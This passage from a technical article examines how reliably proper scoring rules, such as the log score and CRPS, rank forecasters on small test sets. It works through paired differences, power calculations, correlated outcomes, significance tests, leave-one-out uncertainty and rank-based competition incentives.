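C's log score varies four times as much as A's, because halving the predicted standard deviation quadruples the penalty for every miss. D's log score hardly varies, because its predictions are so wide that every standardised error is small. Ten outcomes are enough to estimate D's expected score to within about 0.1 nats. A small standard error therefore does not show that a forecaster is good. The CRPS varies less than the log score for A, B and C, but its expected values are also smaller, and A's standard error of 0.13 is 23% of its expected CRPS.

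Heinrich-Mertsching, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2021) note in *Validation of point process predictions with proper scoring rules* that a mean score over a small set of forecasts and outcomes often has a large uncertainty. Published tables of scores less often report the size of that uncertainty.

These figures assume that the analyst can compute each score exactly. A score estimated from parameter draws also varies with the draws, and adding test outcomes does not necessarily reduce that variation. Gustafsson and Villani (2026), in *Log predictive density score estimation in the presence of outliers*, show that the standard estimate from posterior draws can be extremely variable and severely biased when the test data contain outliers, enough to favour the wrong model. They found it far more efficient to compute the log marginal likelihood of all the data (the log density that the model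 assigns to the data before fitting) and subtract that of the training data. This gives a joint score for the whole test set, so it can't always replace the mean of separate scores.

### Paired differences

Comparing two models is easier than measuring either one, provided that both predict the same outcomes. The paired difference is the difference between the two models' scores on one outcome. For A and B the squared noise cancels, leaving

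A's log score − B's log score = (e − 0.5)²/2 − e²/2 = 0.125 − 0.5e.

The mean of this difference is 0.125 nats and its standard deviation is 0.5, which is smaller than the standard deviation of either score alone. If the noise is −2.5, A scores −4.04, which is 2.63 nats below its expected score, and B scores −5.42, which is 3.88 below its own. The difference between them is 1.38, only 1.25 above its mean, because most of the shortfall is common to both scores and cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

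The variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance, which measures how much the scores rise and fall together. For A and B, this is 0.5 + 0.75 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.25. If they had predicted different test sets, the covariance would be zero and the variance 1.25, five times as large. With ten outcomes, the standard error of the gap is 0.16 nats when the forecasters share a test set and 0.35 when they do not. Comparing a new model's score with a published score from another test set loses this reduction in standard error.

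As two models' predictions become more alike, more of the noise cancels, but the gap between their mean scores shrinks faster than the noise does. If a forecaster's only fault is a bias of b, its paired difference from A is b²/2 − be, which has mean b²/2 and standard deviation b, so halving the bias halves the noise and cuts the gap to a quarter.

| Bias | Expected gap (nats) | Standard deviation of the paired difference | Outcomes needed for 80% power |
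|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 25 |
| 0.5 (B) | 0.125 | 0.5 | 99 |
| 0.25 | 0.031 | 0.25 | 396 |

The last column gives the number of outcomes at which a one-sided test at the 5% level would detect the gap 80% of the time. Under this test, A counts as better only if the observed mean difference is more than 1.645 standard errors above zero, which would happen 5% of the time if there were no real difference between the forecasters. For the observed difference to exceed this threshold in 80% of test sets, the expected gap has to be another 0.84 standard errors higher, or 2.49 standard errors above zero. For B the standard error is 0.5/√n, and setting 0.125 equal to 2.49 × 0.5/√n gives n = 99.

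A gap too small to detect may still matter. *Understanding predictive information criteria for Bayesian models* (2013) gives the example of a survey question to which 60% of people answer yes. A model that predicts 60% beats one that predicts 50% by only 0.02 nats per respondent. By the calculation above, detecting that gap with 80% power would take about 600 respondents, yet an error of ten percentage points could change the predicted winner of an election.

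A and B are also an easy case because nobody fitted them to data. In *Uncertainty in Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation Based Model Comparison*, Sivula, Magnusson and colleagues (2020) studied models that are fitted and tested on the same observations, with each observation predicted from all the others. In 2,000 simulated data sets of 128 observations each, when two regression models made similar predictions, the estimated difference in predictive performance had a highly skewed distribution and tended to be high when the true difference was low. For one case, in which the larger model had an extra variable with no real effect, they proved that the error stays skewed however large the data set is. They also say that the usual measures of uncertainty are unreliable when the data set is small or contains outliers that the models don't allow for.

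### How often the wrong forecaster wins

The paired difference between A and B is Gaussian, so its mean over n outcomes is too, with mean 0.125 and standard deviation 0.5/√n. A gets the better mean log score with probability Φ(0.125√n/0.5) = Φ(√n/4), where Φ is the standard Gaussian cumulative distribution function. This probability is 71% with five outcomes, 79% with ten, 91% with thirty and 99% with a hundred. So on a test set of ten, B, the biased forecaster, beats A, who knows the true distribution, about one time in five.

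Whether C or D beats A depends only on the average squared noise in the test set. C beats A when this average is below 0.46, and D beats A when it is above 1.85. Since n times the average has a chi-squared distribution with n degrees of freedom, the probabilities of these outcomes can also be calculated exactly.

| Test outcomes | B beats A | C beats A | D beats A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 50% | 17% |
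| 5 | 29% | 20% | 10% |
| 10 | 21% | 8.5% | 4.7% |
| 30 | 9% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| 100 | 0.6% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Surprisingly, C beats A about twice as often as D does on test sets of five or ten, even though C has the worst expected log score of the four, 0.81 nats below A's, and D's is only 0.32 below. This happens because their losses are spread differently. D loses to A on 83% of outcomes, by at most 0.69 nats each time, so even a few outcomes usually show that D is worse. C beats A on half of all outcomes, by up to 0.69 nats, but occasionally loses by an enormous amount. About 45% of A's expected advantage over C comes from the 4.6% of outcomes whose noise exceeds 2 in absolute value, and a test set of ten contains no such outcome 63% of the time.

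One miss can change the result completely. Suppose the noise in ten outcomes has sizes 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2. The signs make no difference to A or C. C narrowly wins on this quiet test set. Now suppose the smallest value is 2.5 instead of 0.1.

| Noise in the ten outcomes | A's mean log score | C's mean log score |
|---|---|---|
| As listed | −1.14 | −1.12 |
| With one 0.1 changed to 2.5 | −1.45 | −2.37 |

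A single outcome lowered C's mean score by 1.25 nats and A's by 0.31. About 12% of test sets of ten contain an outcome with noise at least that large. The other 88% tend to overstate C's performance, and an analyst with one of these test sets cannot tell from the scores that such an outcome is missing.

Under the CRPS, the same change worsens C's mean by 0.21 and A's by 0.17, so the gap between them changes by only about 0.04. This stability doesn't make the CRPS better at identifying the right forecaster. On test sets of ten, B has a better mean CRPS than A about 22% of the time, C about 13% and D about 4%. C beats A more often than under the log score because its expected CRPS is so close to A's.

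| Faulty forecaster | Outcomes needed for 80% power, log score | Outcomes needed, CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| B (biased) | 99 | 102 |
| C (overconfident) | 43 | 50 |
| D (underconfident) | 18 | 18 |

These numbers are based on a Gaussian distribution for the mean difference, which is exact for B under the log score and rough elsewhere. They suggest that, for a single outcome variable with Gaussian noise, the choice between the two rules matters much less than the number of outcomes.

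#### Counting the misses

Coelho (2026), in *Comparing tail forecasts*, works out an extreme version of C's case for prediction intervals. Analysts can grade these with the interval score, which is the interval's width plus a penalty proportional to how far the outcome falls outside it. For 99% intervals, the penalty is 200 times that distance. When the outcome lies inside both of two intervals, their scores differ only by the difference in their widths, which is known beforehand, so only misses add information. Coelho therefore argues that the number of misses is the real sample size. Ten thousand outcomes produce little more than a hundred misses of a 99% interval, and a year of 250 trading days produces about six misses of a 97.5% limit.

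This scarcity favors the narrower forecaster. Coelho simulated pairs of forecasters with equal expected scores and applied a standard test to 250 outcomes. The narrower forecaster should have come out better in 2.5% of runs. With 99% intervals, it did so in 12.0% of runs when the outcomes were Gaussian and 18.6% when they had heavy tails. The wider forecaster came out better in at most 2.8% of runs in any setting. The excess shrank as the expected number of misses grew, but in every setting with fewer than 25 expected misses, the error rate was more than twice what it should have been.

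Real data showed a similar pattern. Coelho compared six models of stock-market losses on seven indices, in windows of 250 days. When a window's test significantly favoured the less cautious model at the 97.5% level, the ranking over all the other days contradicted that result 18.4% of the time. It contradicted results that favoured the more cautious model only 6.9% of the time.

The log score and the CRPS don't have such a clear boundary, because every outcome changes both of them a little. But the error is in the same direction as for C, so with any score it is worth counting how many test outcomes could have hurt the sharper model's score before concluding that it is the better of the two.

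### Two forecasters in an ideal world

*Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World*, published in the journal of the forecasting website Metaculus, addresses the same question for yes/no events like those in forecasting tournaments. The simulation drew 1,000 true probabilities evenly between 0 and 1, then drew an outcome from each. One forecaster always stated the true probability. Four others stated it with random errors, which were larger for each successive forecaster.

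The author added Gaussian errors to the log odds, ln [p/(1 − p)], because a move from 94.5% to 99.5% is a much bigger change of opinion than one from 50% to 55%. The errors had standard deviations of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 1. Those with a standard deviation of 0.5 move a forecast by 6.5 percentage points on average. The author repeated the experiment 1,000 times and scored the forecasters with the logarithmic penalty, where lower is better. The perfect forecaster averaged 0.501 and the noisiest 0.581.

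In a tournament of 50 questions, the noisiest forecaster beat the perfect one about 8% of the time, and one with half as much noise did so about 24% of the time. It was harder to show a statistically significant difference than to get the better score, and even with 100 questions and a fairly large difference in skill, a test on the paired differences was significant in fewer than half of the repetitions.

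A reader confirmed the order of magnitude by calculation, without a simulation. Suppose each event has a 45% chance of happening, and one forecaster always says 45% while another always says 55%. The second looks more accurate whenever more than half of the events happen. The probability of this is 24% with 51 events and still 8% with 201.

Another commenter on the post suggests that if 100 questions cannot separate two forecasters, perhaps the difference between them is too small to matter. The reply was that a forecaster who is consistently wrong by ten percentage points is noticeably worse, and that a standard test has trouble detecting even that. The survey example above supports the reply. The commenter's point is reasonable for people choosing between two forecasters, since picking the wrong one of a nearly equal pair does little harm on average. It is weaker for anyone who wants to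 claim that a new method is an improvement. For scale, one commenter reports that average scores among the top 20 forecasters in a Metaculus tournament differed by about 0.05, somewhat less than the 0.08 between the perfect forecaster and the noisiest one.

### Regions of reliability

*Regions of Reliability in the Evaluation of Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts* (Marcotte, Zantedeschi and colleagues, 2023) is the most systematic study of scoring rules on small test sets. It covers multivariate forecasts, in which each prediction is a joint distribution for many quantities, such as the output of every power station in a network over the next day. Each test outcome is therefore a set of values, usually from one window of a time series.

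The team built 19 kinds of faulty forecast, each differing from a known true distribution in one respect, such as a mean, a standard deviation or the correlations between variables. For each fault, they ran 1,000 simulated trials to estimate the mean and variance of the paired difference between the scores of the faulty forecast and the true one. From these they calculated the power of a one-sided test at the 5% level with n = 30 outcomes, treating the mean difference as Gaussian. They chose 30 because it is a realistic number of windows and roughly the point where the Gaussian approximation becomes safe. When they checked the approximation on their own experiments, only the 2% with the most extreme tails departed from it visibly.

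To make the faults comparable, they adjusted the size of each one until the log score had exactly 80% power to detect it. For a single Gaussian variable, the resulting errors are large. The mean has to be off by 0.91 standard deviations, or the true standard deviation has to be 2.45 times or 0.58 times the stated one. B's bias of 0.5 is well below 0.91, and the true standard deviation is twice C's stated one, a little below 2.45 times. With 30 outcomes, the same method gives the log score a power of 39% against B, 67% against C and 95% against D.

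The team then asked how well other scoring rules detect the faults that the log score detects 80% of the time. They varied the number of variables from 16 to 4,096. They estimated the CRPS from random draws, scoring each variable separately and averaging the results.

| Fault in the forecast | Power of the CRPS (log score: 0.80) |
|---|---|
| Wrong mean, Gaussian variables | 0.74–0.84 |
| Wrong standard deviation | 0.40–0.72 |
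| Wrong skewness | 0.26–0.33 |
| Wrong correlations | 0.08–0.09 |
| One peak too many or too few | 0.09 |

Each figure is an average over the different numbers of variables, at the most favourable number of draws. The ranges cover different versions of the fault and two ways of computing the CRPS. A rule that ignored the forecasts would have a power of 0.05, so the CRPS could barely detect wrong correlations, which is unavoidable when it scores each variable separately. The rules designed for joint distributions did better on correlations but still much worse than the log score. Marcotte and colleagues conclude that none of the alternatives is a good substitute for the log score across all the faults.

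With fewer draws than variables, the power of the CRPS to detect a wrong mean fell below 20%, and the CRPS would have needed about 300 test outcomes to match the log score.

A further experiment treated a model fitted to real solar power data as the truth. An electricity seller who relied on the forecast made 2.3% less profit when the correlations between plants were removed from it. The log score detected this fault essentially every time, while the CRPS had a power of 0.05. Adding a small constant to every predicted value instead cut profit by 5.1%, and both rules detected this fault.

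Of these results, only the size of the errors that thirty outcomes can miss carries over to predictions of a single number. Such predictions involve no correlations between variables, and with exact scores the CRPS needs about as many outcomes as the log score to detect B, C and D. The larger shortfall for standard deviations in the study probably comes partly from the random draws, which add noise to the CRPS but not to a log score computed from the density.

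Many published comparisons use far fewer than thirty evaluation windows. Marcotte and colleagues reviewed recent papers on multivariate forecasting and list six standard data sets, two with five windows, three with seven and one with 57. By their method, if the log score would detect a fault 80% of the time with thirty windows, it would detect the same fault 33% of the time with seven and 26% with five. More data are often available. For example, the electricity data set has 5,790 time points, but researchers typically test on seven windows from it. Marcotte and colleagues recommend first using many more test outcomes, then more draws per forecast.

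### When outcomes are correlated

Each of the seven windows of the electricity data covers 8,880 values. Whether having so many values makes the mean score less variable depends on how strongly the scores within a window are correlated.

The formula s/√n assumes independence. If every pair of scores has the same correlation ρ, the variance of the mean is larger by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)ρ, so the test set is only as informative as

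n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent outcomes. This is the effective sample size. With 30 outcomes and a correlation of 0.1, it is 30/3.9, or 7.7. Adding outcomes of the same kind can never raise it above 1/ρ, which is 10 in this case. A window of 8,880 values whose scores had an average correlation of just 0.01 would count as about 99.

In Marcotte and colleagues' benchmark, by contrast, the variables in the tests of means are independent. With thirty outcomes, the log score could detect a bias of 0.014 standard deviations when all 4,096 variables shared it, compared with 0.91 when only one variable was biased. Real quantities measured in the same network on the same day are correlated, so they would give a much smaller improvement.

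The effective number of outcomes depends on the correlation between scores, or between paired differences when comparing models. These two correlations can be quite different. Suppose the four forecasters predict the temperature in ten neighbouring towns on one day, and the noise in any two towns has a correlation of 0.3 because the same unexpected cloud covers all of them. A's log score depends on the square of the noise, and when two Gaussian noise terms have a correlation of 0.3, their squares have a correlation of 0.09. For measuring A's own score, the ten towns therefore count as 10/1.81, or 5.5, independent outcomes. The paired difference between A and B depends on the noise itself and keeps the full correlation of 0.3, because a shared surprise in one direction helps or harms a biased forecaster in every town at once. For that comparison the towns count as only 2.7 independent outcomes,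 and the probability that A beats B drops from 79% to 66%.

Scores for consecutive outcomes are also correlated, although the correlation usually fades with time. If each score has a correlation of r with the next, r² with the one after that, and so on, the mean of a long series of n scores is about as precise as the mean of n(1 − r)/(1 + r) independent scores. With r = 0.5, thirty consecutive days give about the same precision as ten independent ones. The power calculations for thirty windows assume that the windows are independent, but evaluation windows taken from one time series are consecutive, so the true power may be lower still.

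Reusing data can also make scores correlated. In leave-one-out testing, each observation helps fit the models that predict the others. Sivula and colleagues point out that the scores are therefore not independent, even if the observations are.

Tournament questions are correlated when they share a cause. Ten questions about ten countries' inflation next year may all depend on the price of oil. The Metaculus Journal simulation assumed independent questions, and according to its write-up, real tournaments would need more questions because of this correlation. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) say in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* that evaluating AI forecasters takes many diverse questions. Earlier automated systems drew on recurring sources such as weather and stock prices, which limited the diversity of their questions, so the team built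 a system that generates more varied ones.

The loss of independent evidence can be large even when the measurements look different. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected the published results of 84 AI models on 133 benchmarks covering mathematics, coding, general knowledge and other skills. Two underlying numbers per model explained more than 90% of the variation in the results, and five benchmarks were enough to predict a model's other results to within about four points. The same arithmetic applies to scores of probabilistic predictions. Counting the 133 benchmarks as 133 independent comparisons between two models would greatly overstate the evidence, as would counting ten towns under one cloud as ten separate tests.

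## Deciding from few outcomes whether one model predicts better

Calculating the error rates in the previous section required knowing the true distribution of the noise. An analyst with real data has only a few scores, and must use them to estimate both the difference between two models and its uncertainty.

Suppose the analyst has ten days of log scores for A and C, but doesn't know that A is the correct forecaster and C the overconfident one. The outcomes are the set of ten from the previous section that included one large miss, in arbitrary order. Each entry is A's score minus C's, in nats.

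| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | 0.042 | 1.467 | −0.453 | 0.267 | −0.558 | 8.682 | −0.318 | −0.633 | 0.807 | −0.153 |

The mean difference is 0.915 in A's favour, and the expected difference, which the analyst can't see, is 0.81. Each forecaster did better on five days, but almost all of A's lead comes from day 6.

### The paired t interval

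The ten differences have a standard deviation of 2.81, so the standard error of their mean is 2.81/√10, or 0.89. A 95% t interval extends 2.26 standard errors either side of the mean, from −1.09 to 2.92. The multiplier is larger than the usual 1.96 because the standard error is estimated from only ten numbers. The interval includes zero, so we can't tell from these data which forecaster is better.

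The method assumes that the differences are independent and roughly Gaussian. If they are exactly Gaussian, the interval contains the expected difference 95% of the time, and an interval that used 1.96 would contain it 92% of the time.

An outlier raises both the mean and the standard error. If one difference is very large and the rest are negligible, both equal that difference divided by n, so the ratio of the mean to the standard error is 1 however large the outlier is. Here the ratio is 1.03. A single very large miss by C can therefore never produce a significant result on its own, even though such a miss is the kind of evidence that shows a forecaster is overconfident.

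The opposite error is harder to notice. If the noise on day 6 had been 0.1 instead of 2.5, the mean difference would have been −0.02, with an interval from −0.52 to 0.48. This interval is much narrower and excludes the true value of 0.81. When the differences are skewed, a sample without the rare large value underestimates both the mean and the standard error.

### Why two overlapping intervals settle nothing

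Many published comparisons show a separate error bar for each model, and readers check whether the bars overlap. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, which tests statistical methods for small AI evaluations, Arawjo (2026) points out that this check doesn't show whether the best-scoring model is really best.

The log scores of A and B have standard deviations of 0.71 and 0.87 per outcome, but their paired difference has a standard deviation of 0.5. Separate 95% intervals for the two means stop overlapping when the gap between the means exceeds 1.96 × (0.71 + 0.87)/√n. The 95% interval for the paired difference excludes zero when the gap exceeds 1.96 × 0.5/√n. At the expected gap of 0.125 nats, the separate intervals need about 610 outcomes to stop overlapping, while the paired interval needs about 62 to exclude zero.

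The paired standard error can't exceed the sum of the two separate ones, so intervals that don't overlap indicate a difference. If they overlap, there could be anything from no difference to a clear one.

### The bootstrap

The bootstrap replaces the Gaussian assumption with resampling. The analyst draws ten differences at random from the table, with replacement, takes their mean, and repeats this thousands of times. The percentile interval is the range containing the middle 95% of these means. The method assumes that the ten observed differences represent the distribution they came from well.

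For this table the interval runs from about −0.2 to 2.8. About 35% of the resamples leave out day 6, and another 26% include it at least twice, so the result depends heavily on how often that day is drawn. No resample can contain a worse miss than the one on day 6, and resampling the quieter version of the table would never produce a large miss.

The percentile interval is also too narrow for well-behaved data, because it does not account for error in the estimated spread. With ten Gaussian differences, it is about 18% narrower than the t interval and contains the expected difference only about 90% of the time.

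#### The argument over small language-model evaluations

In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue against using the standard interval, the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. The interval relies on the central limit theorem, by which the mean of many independent values is approximately Gaussian. They simulated 80,000 tests of 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions marked right or wrong, and counted how often each kind of interval contained the model's true accuracy. With 100 questions, the standard 95% interval contained it 92.5% of the time. If a model answers every question correctly, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval has no width. Bootstrap intervals were also too narrow.

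They recommend the Wilson interval, which is designed for proportions, or a Bayesian interval that starts from a uniform prior on the accuracy. They accept that the standard interval works when its assumptions hold, but argue that it is hard to tell in advance whether a test set is large enough, and that the alternatives are just as easy to apply.

Later work supports the criticism. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) found that with fewer than 50 cases and a high true proportion, 95% intervals often contained the truth less than 90% of the time, and in some settings only about 60%. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), a study of AI agents that operate computers, found that intervals contained the truth 25% of the time with three runs per task configuration.

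Researchers agree less about the remedy. In Arawjo's simulations of two models answering the same questions, an interval devised by Bonett and Price was more reliable in the worst cases than the paired Bayesian method that Bowyer and colleagues propose. Arawjo strongly advises against bootstrap intervals for fewer than 100 items. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* reached 95% coverage with a bootstrap, but only by resampling every level of its nested data. Resampling the repeated runs alone gave 17% coverage.

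Most of this evidence concerns answers marked right or wrong, so only part of it applies to scores of probabilistic predictions. Differences in log score or CRPS are continuous, so they will almost never produce an interval of zero width, and the Wilson interval doesn't apply to them. Arawjo recommends a t interval on a log-odds scale for continuous scores with fixed limits, but the log score has no lower limit. Arawjo's software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items, so it would report none for the ten-day table.

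### The sign-flip permutation test

The sign-flip test assumes that if two models are equally good, each difference was as likely to favour one as the other. It keeps the sizes of the ten differences and considers all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways of giving them plus and minus signs. In 432 of these, the total is at least as far from zero as the observed total of 9.15. The p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the models were equally good, is therefore 432/1,024, or 0.42.

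The outlier is larger than the other nine differences combined, so every total has the same sign as the outlier. The p-value therefore depends only on the other nine, and would still be 0.42 if C's miss on day 6 had lowered its log score by 800 nats.

The test needs no Gaussian assumption and is exact at any sample size, but only if the differences are independent and their distribution is symmetric about zero when the models are equally good. A sharp forecaster and a cautious one can have equal expected scores even when the distribution of their score differences is not symmetric. The test can then wrongly favour the sharp forecaster if its rare large losses don't appear in the test set.

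The number of sign patterns also limits how small the p-value can be. Ten differences that all have the same sign give a p-value of 2/1,024, or 0.002. Five give 2/32, or 0.06, so a two-sided test on five outcomes can never reach significance at the 5% level.

### The Diebold–Mariano test for forecasts in sequence

If each daily forecast looks three days ahead, an unexpected storm affects the errors of three consecutive forecasts, so neighbouring score differences are correlated. Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano proposed a test in 1995 that allows for this correlation. Shin and Schor (2026) describe it in *ForeComp*, together with a package of alternatives.

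For forecasts made h days ahead, the test statistic is

DM = √n × (mean difference)/σ̂, where σ̂² = γ₀ + 2(γ₁ + … + γₕ₋₁).

Here γ₀ is the variance of the differences, calculated with n as the divisor. To get γⱼ, the analyst takes each pair of differences j days apart, multiplies their deviations from the overall mean, adds up the products and divides by n. The sum stops at h − 1 because the errors of well-made forecasts at least h days apart don't depend on the same unexpected events. The original test compares the statistic with 1.96.

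With few outcomes this finds differences too often. In 1997 David Harvey, Stephen Leybourne and Paul Newbold proposed multiplying the statistic by

√{[n + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/n]/n}

and comparing it with the t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, for which the 5% threshold is 2.26 when n is 10. When h is 1, the corrected test is exactly the paired t test.

The table applies both versions to the ten differences, treating them as forecasts made one to four days ahead.

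| Days ahead (h) | Estimated variance σ̂² | Original statistic | Corrected statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.09 | 1.09 | 1.03 |
| 2 | 3.45 | 1.56 | 1.32 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 2.51 | 1.88 |
| 4 | −0.14 | none | none |

Every row uses the same data. The days are independent, and the correct variance is 4.5 throughout. But the estimated variance shrinks as h grows, because the outlier lies far above the mean and most of its neighbours lie below the mean, which makes the estimated covariances negative. At three days ahead, A is significantly better according to the original test. At four days ahead, the estimated variance is negative, so the test statistic cannot be computed.

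Newer versions of the test give distant pairs less weight, so the variance can't be negative, and use a higher threshold to allow for error in estimating the variance. With the formulas Shin and Schor give for one such version, the statistic for the ten days is 1.90 and the threshold is 3.48. Their example compares professional forecasts of US output growth with a no-change forecast over 40 quarters. The original and corrected statistics were 2.79 and 2.76, both significant, but the difference was not significant under any of the four newer tests. Shin and Schor recommend trusting the newer tests in such cases, since their simulations show that the traditional ones can reject equal accuracy far too often in short samples.

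Samples of this size are common in economics. For example, *Prediction intervals for economic fixed-event forecasts* (2022) runs Diebold–Mariano tests on 36 to 42 outcomes per forecast horizon.

#### Reading the total as evidence

Some researchers also interpret the summed log-score difference directly. *A New Perspective of the Meese-Rogoff Puzzle* (Fan, Maneesoonthorn and Song, 2025) tested exchange-rate models on 200 months and treated a lead of more than 3 nats over a random walk as strong support. By that rule, the ten-day total of 9.15 nats strongly favours A.

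This would be a fair reading if one of the two models were exactly right, since A gave the ten outcomes about 9,400 times as much density as C did. Usually both models are wrong to some degree, and we want to know which predicts better on average. We can't tell that from these ten outcomes, because a single day supplies 8.68 of the 9.15 nats in A's favor.

Few of the Diebold–Mariano tests that Fan and colleagues ran on squared errors were significant. They then combined 84 of the test statistics in one further test and reported a p-value of 0.0000. But the 84 statistics come from seven models and twelve horizons applied to the same exchange rate, so they are far from independent, and the p-value overstates the evidence.

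### Cross-validation and the missing variance estimate

When there are only twenty observations, setting aside a test set leaves substantially less data for fitting the model. Leave-one-out cross-validation fits the model to all the observations except one, scores its prediction for that one, and repeats this for each observation. This gives twenty scores, each from a model fitted to the other nineteen observations.

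This reuse of data makes the scores correlated. Suppose each paired difference has variance s² and any two have covariance c. The variance of the mean difference is then [s² + (n − 1)c]/n. A component shared by all the differences shifts them together without changing their spread, so the expected sample variance is only s² − c. The usual formula divides the sample variance by n and therefore gives (s² − c)/n on average. With ten differences and a correlation of 0.1, that is 0.09s², while the true variance is 0.19s², which makes the standard error about 31% too small.

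Correcting this would require knowing c, but a single data set provides only one mean and nothing to compare it with. Sivula and colleagues cite a 2004 proof by Yoshua Bengio and Yves Grandvalet that no estimator of this variance is unbiased in general. Unbiased estimators do exist for certain models.

#### Three cases in which the usual standard error misleads

Sivula and colleagues simulated data sets of 16 to 1,024 observations, 2,000 for each setting, and compared two regression models, one of which had an extra variable. They varied the true effect of that variable, and in some runs shifted one observation by 20 standard deviations. Because they knew the process that generated the data, they could compare the estimated uncertainty with the actual errors.

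When the two models made similar predictions, the standard error was mostly too small. This does limited harm in practice, because choosing the wrong model then reduces predictive accuracy only slightly. As the models became more different, the errors became less skewed and the Gaussian approximation improved.

An extreme outlier that neither model allowed for could bias the estimated difference between them, moving it towards zero, away from zero or to the wrong sign, depending on the situation. A more precise standard error doesn't correct this bias and may make a wrong answer look more certain. The recommendation is to check and improve the models before comparing them.

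With fewer than about 100 observations, the estimated uncertainty became less reliable even when the models were well specified and clearly different. This threshold is approximate. In further simulations with 128 observations and a moderate effect, the Gaussian approximation fitted well, but more data are needed when the differences are small or the models are slightly misspecified.

The team also tried the Bayesian bootstrap, which gives the observations random weights instead of resampling them, and found no practical benefit. All these results are for the log score, so they don't show whether the uncertainty would be easier to estimate with the CRPS, which may be more robust to outliers.

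#### Warnings in the loo software

These findings led to a change in loo, a widely used R package for leave-one-out comparisons. For each model, loo reports the total difference in log score from the best model, the standard error of that difference, and the probability that the model is worse, assuming a Gaussian error. Since version 2.10, released in 2026, it also flags any comparison with fewer than 100 observations or a total difference below 4 nats. If both conditions apply, it shows only the warning about the number of observations.

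Vehtari and Bockting (2025), in *Uncertainty in Bayesian LOO-CV Model Comparison*, suggest doubling the standard error as a cautious rule of thumb for small data sets. Their example compares four models of the energy content of milk in 17 primate species. The best model predicts it from body mass and the share of the brain that is neocortex.

| Model | Total difference from the best | Standard error | Probability of being worse | After doubling the standard error |
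|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body mass only | −3.1 | 1.1 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Neither variable | −3.3 | 2.0 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Neocortex only | −3.7 | 2.1 | 0.96 | 0.81 |

Vehtari and Bockting conclude that there is no practical or statistical difference in predictive performance, although the fourth column, read without the warnings, would seem to show that one model predicts better. The data still contain information about the two variables, since the 95% intervals for both effects exclude zero in the best model. Predictive comparisons are often less certain than parameter estimates, because they also include the noise in each individual outcome.

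Doubling is only a rule of thumb and doesn't correct the skewness. For A and C, it would lower the probability that C is worse from 0.85 to 0.70.

The warning about small differences addresses a separate confusion. The probability that a model is worse includes differences of any size, so it can be close to 1 even when the difference is too small to matter. In the forum thread *New loo package CRAN release v.2.10.0*, a user reported two models with essentially identical predictions. The total difference was −0.1, with a standard error so small that it rounded to zero, and the probability that the second model was worse was 1.00.

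Improving the models can help more than improving the test. Vehtari and Bockting also compare models of reaction times in 18 sleep-deprived people. With Gaussian noise, letting the effect of sleep loss vary between people improved the total score by 14 nats with a standard error of 9.7, because a few outliers dominated the differences. With Student-t noise, which allows for outliers, the improvement was 45 nats with a standard error of 8.6.

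#### A comparison on five outcomes

*Leave-one-out comparison of ultralight dark matter and environmental models* (Tiruvaskar and Gordon, 2026) compares four explanations for the background of low-frequency gravitational waves that astronomers detect by timing pulsars. The comparison uses only five outcomes, the five lowest frequency bins. A flexible model that assumes no particular physical mechanism had the best total score, but it led the others by only 0.4 to 2.0 standard errors.

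Another comparison looked far more decisive. A simplified dark-matter model beat a more realistic version in all five bins, by 0.23, 0.47, 0.40, 0.50 and 0.34 nats. The total difference is 1.94 nats, about 8 times its standard error of 0.24. A paired t test would give a p-value of about 0.001.

Tiruvaskar and Gordon decline to call this significant. They used the jackknife, recalculating the ratio with each bin left out in turn, and found that the ratio had an error of about 4. Their caution seems right. The ratio is large because the five differences happen to be close together, and five are too few to estimate reliably how much such differences vary. The sign-flip test can't give a p-value below 0.06, this pair had the largest ratio of the six possible pairs, and both of loo's conditions for a warning apply.

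### Why a single prize rewards extreme predictions

Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters maximize their expected score by reporting what they believe, but this may not maximize their chance of coming first. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) gives an example. Suppose ten forecasters all believe that an event has a 90% chance of happening. If they all report 90%, they tie, and each has a 10% chance of the prize. If one reports 95% instead, that forecaster wins outright whenever the event happens, and so has a 90% chance of the prize. The quadratic score is still proper, but the prize depends only on rank, so it doesn't matter how far behind the forecaster finishes if the event doesn't happen.

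Honest forecasting can even make it impossible to win the prize. Three forecasters might give identical forecasts for every event except one, for which the first states the true probability, the second says 0% and the third says 100%. Either the second or the third will then have the best score, so the first cannot win.

The same thing happens with continuous outcomes and the log score. Suppose two forecasters know the true distribution from the four-forecaster example, but the first reports its standard deviation correctly as 1 and the second reports 0.99. The second forecaster's expected score is very slightly worse, but their mean score is the higher of the two 68% of the time with one outcome, 55% with ten, 52% with thirty and 49% with a hundred.

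Witkowski and colleagues propose a lottery instead. With N forecasters and one event, each forecaster's chance of winning is

(1/N) × (1 + own score − average score of the others),

where the score is 1 minus the quadratic penalty. Nobody's report affects the other forecasters' scores, so the only way to improve one's chance is to improve one's own expected score, and honesty is again the best policy. For several events, the organisers run one lottery per event and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. This works only if the forecasters believe the events are independent.

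The drawback is that luck strongly affects the result when there are few events. In the earlier example with a 70% chance of rain, the expert who says 70% would win a one-event lottery against the one who says 90% only 52% of the time, though this is still better than the 30% chance under the usual rule.

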